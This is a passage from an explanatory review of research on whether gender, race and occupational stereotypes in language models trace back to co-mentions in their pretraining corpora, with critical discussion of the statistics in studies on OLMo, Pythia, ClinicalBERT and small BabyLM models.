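A companion study, *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), searched the 1.2 trillion tokens of RedPajama for 18 diseases and for group terms within 50 words on either side. About 43% of disease mentions had a gender term nearby, but only about 8% had a race term. Terms for Black people made up 45.7% of the race terms near diseases and terms for white people made up 37.7%, while the two groups make up 12% and 58% of the US population. Hansen and colleagues suggest that writers leave white patients' race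 unstated, and that some uses of "black" refer to the colour.

Hansen and colleagues compared these shares with the patient cases GPT-4 generated in an earlier study. Black patients with hypertension were slightly over-represented in the text and very heavily over-represented in GPT-4's cases. But Hispanic patients with tuberculosis were under-represented in the text and over-represented in GPT-4's cases. Hansen and colleagues call the results mixed. The evidence is also indirect, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training corpus and trained the model further after pretraining.

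### Four axes in ROBBIE

In ROBBIE, Esiobu and colleagues found no strong evidence that model bias follows term frequency. For each demographic axis, such as age, they compared how unevenly its terms occur with how much two chatbots' replies varied between groups. Age terms had the most uneven frequencies, but age had the lowest bias of the four axes in BlenderBot 2.0.

This is weak evidence against a link. With only four axes, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly by chance once in 24 tries, so the comparison could hardly have established a relationship if one existed. Esiobu and colleagues also point out that the chatbots were trained on different text from the corpora they counted.

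### Occupations from pretraining to alignment

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo 7B and Dolma, the corpus it was trained on. They sampled 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. They then had three versions of the model write over 3 million texts from prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]".

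The share of women in the base model's texts correlated strongly with their share in Dolma, but the imbalance was larger in the model's texts. The average distance from an even split was 0.25 in the corpus and 0.35 in the model's texts, which is like moving from 75:25 to 85:15. Part of the increase may come from the scoring, because Thaler and colleagues discarded any generated text that contained both male and female words. If each text had two gendered words, chosen independently and female 25% of the time, only 10% of the remaining texts would be female. In practice, pronouns in a short text usually agree in gender, so the effect of the scoring is probably much smaller.

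Further training on preference data, which pairs preferred answers with rejected ones, changed the result. The model then over-represented women in most occupations, though less so in traditionally male ones. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) also found that training after pretraining increases female attributions across occupations, while the base model's stereotypes persist. Pretraining counts may therefore give some idea of which jobs a finished model associates with women, but they can't show how often it will write about women overall.

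### Co-mentions in OLMo 2 and Pythia

The best evidence that co-mentions matter comes from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026), which studied over 780 versions of models saved at different stages of training. It used CrowS-Pairs, as Görge and colleagues did, and a similar benchmark, StereoSet. Both contain paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The score is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype.

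For each pair, they measured how strongly the corpus favours the stereotype, using pointwise mutual information (PMI) and a window of 40 words on either side:

corpus preference = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

Suppose "lazy" occurs 100,000 times in the corpus, including 200 times near a mention of Italy, while "diligent" occurs 20,000 times, including 20 times near a mention of Italy. The share of occurrences near "Italy" is twice as high for "lazy" as for "diligent", so the corpus preference is about 1 on the logarithmic scale. The total number of mentions of Italy cancels out. The researchers also controlled for word frequency and sentence length, so the test measures co-mentions separately from how often the corpus mentions a group.

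Corpus preference and model preference were compared for OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, using samples of each model's own pretraining corpus. Untrained models showed no positive relationship between the two. From step 2,000 onwards, the relationship was positive and statistically significant on both benchmarks, and it held for most types of bias. It remained fairly stable for the rest of pretraining, and in OLMo 2 it largely persisted through the later stages of training. The relationship may still be weak, because the benchmarks have 1,677 and 2,106 pairs, enough for a correlation of only 0.05 to be significant.

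The method has little data on rare groups. Yahia and colleagues add 1 to every count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If a group never appears near either description in the sample, its corpus preference depends only on how common the two descriptions are. The researchers then control for that, so the pair contributes almost no information about how writers describe the group.

Some of the benchmark's categories are also small, with 65 pairs on disability and 72 on physical appearance. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia 410M trained on the same corpus with different random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order of the text. The overall score on the larger set of bias types varied by 3.9 percentage points, but the score for physical appearance varied by 19.4, or 14 of the 72 pairs. Models trained on corpora with identical counts can therefore get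 quite different scores.

The same study also compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text. Removing Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Mixing two corpora didn't change the StereoSet score steadily either. It was 61.0% for Dolma alone, 61.9% for the other corpus alone, and 63.5% for a mixture that was one-quarter Dolma. Most of these gaps are small enough to come from random seeds, since the ten Pythia models had a standard deviation of 0.84 points on this benchmark. Changing the source also changes the topics, style and quality of the text, not just the number of mentions, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of frequency.

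### A clinical model that seems to contradict its corpus

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, June 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about ClinicalBERT, a medical version of BERT trained further on records from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-III). Soetan inserted eight combinations of race and gender into 98 sentences from the records and measured the probability the model assigned to words such as "refused", "agitated" and "requested". Soetan compared each group with white men, then checked whether words that were more or less probable for a group were also more or less common in the notes of patients of that race than in those of white patients.

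In 21 of 32 comparisons, the difference between groups in the model's output was the reverse of the difference in the notes. For example, "refused" occurs 15.4 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 7.8 times in white patients' notes, but the model assigned it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Soetan concludes that the model generated most of its bias rather than inheriting it from the data.

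The count of 32 is confusing because it includes comparisons beyond the 17 statistically significant results that the audit lists. One of the 17 concerns white women and has no matching corpus figure. The model and the notes disagree in 13 of the other 16 (81%), a higher rate than the published 66%. But many of these disagreements depend on very few word occurrences. The rates are all multiples of about 4.17 for Hispanic patients and about 4.76 for Asian patients, so each step probably represents a single occurrence. "Agitated" seems to occur once in the Hispanic notes, never in the Asian notes and six times in the Black notes. One occurrence more or fewer would turn 7 of the 13 disagreements into agreements.

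Even reliable counts would not support the conclusion that ClinicalBERT inherited its associations from the notes. Soetan took patients' race from hospital admission records, but the model learned only from the notes. If a note never states that the patient is Black, the model cannot learn from it to connect "refused" with "Black". The relevant count is how often the two words occur together. BERT had also learned from other text before its medical training, so an association missing from the notes could come from that earlier text.

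The intersectional findings are even more fragile. The corpus rates are for race alone, so the audit compares the model's treatment of Black women with notes about all Black patients. The model gave "presented", as in "the patient presented with", a higher probability for Black women (p = 0.050) but not for Black men (p = 0.340). Soetan treats this result as the clearest case for intersectional analysis, but showing that the two groups differ from each other would need a direct test. The published statistics imply that this result is based on about 20 sentences and that the results for "confused" are based on only five. The audit reports that all 17 findings remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, but a p-value of 0.050 could do so only if the correction left out every non-significant test.

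### Changing the corpus and retraining

Even a strong correlation between corpus counts and a model's behaviour would not show what caused the behaviour. People who write stereotype benchmarks draw on the same culture as people who write web pages, so the benchmarks and web pages will tend to match whether or not the model learned each stereotype from the co-mentions that researchers counted. Yahia and colleagues found that bias in OLMo 2 1B rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, along with general language ability, but many things about a model change quickly at that stage, so the timing doesn't identify the cause either.

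A better test is to change one feature of the corpus, train a new model from scratch, and compare it with a model trained on the original text. The table shows three possible changes to the imaginary corpus of nurses and engineers.

| Corpus | Women: nurses, engineers | Men: nurses, engineers | Women's share of sentences | Nurses among women | Nurses among men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80, 20 | 60, 240 | 25% | 80% | 20% |
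| Triple the sentences about women | 240, 60 | 60, 240 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Redistribute the jobs | 35, 65 | 105, 195 | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every sentence | 140, 260 | 140, 260 | 50% | 35% | 35% |

Tripling the number of sentences about women changes only how often women appear, and redistributing the jobs changes only which jobs appear with each gender. Adding copies of sentences with the genders swapped changes both.

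Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (January 2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, made retraining practical by using a small BERT-like model and a corpus of about 100 million words. Training took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with over 500 for BERT. They first added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence containing a gendered term to the corpus, enlarging it by about 59%. The model trained on this larger corpus had clearly less bias, averaged across the two benchmarks that Yahia and colleagues later used.

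A control run makes this result much more convincing. Trhlik and colleagues trained another model on a corpus enlarged by the same number of randomly chosen duplicates. This model lost as much language ability as the balanced one, but its bias fell only slightly. Without this control, the drop in ability could have explained the balanced model's lower bias, since more capable models tend to score higher for bias. The result also held across four random seeds. Görge and colleagues had found little benefit from balanced text on standard tests, but they only fine-tuned pretrained models.

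The experiment is good evidence that the gender content of a corpus affects bias in small models. It doesn't show that the number of mentions is responsible, because swapped copies also break the link between gender and topic. Testing frequency alone would require a corpus like the second one in the table.

In another experiment, Trhlik and colleagues deleted the 3.4% of sentences that classifiers had labelled toxic or hateful. Bias fell significantly, and deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not have the same effect, so a small amount of text can affect bias far out of proportion to its share of mentions. When they had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences politely, bias fell only a little. They suggest that Llama may have introduced its own biases. The model may also have learned the hostile claims from their polite versions.

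These models are tiny by current standards, and Trhlik and colleagues recommend using them to find promising methods, then confirming those methods on larger models. Their small size would also make it practical to study a combined group, which none of these experiments did. A researcher could add or remove text about Black women while keeping the totals for Black people and for women unchanged, then test the model on sentences about Black women. The main difficulty would be variation between random seeds. If scores varied as much as Pythia's scores for physical appearance, the researcher would need about 25 training runs on each version of the corpus for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change. Fifty runs of the small model would take about 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, roughly what it takes to train BERT three times.
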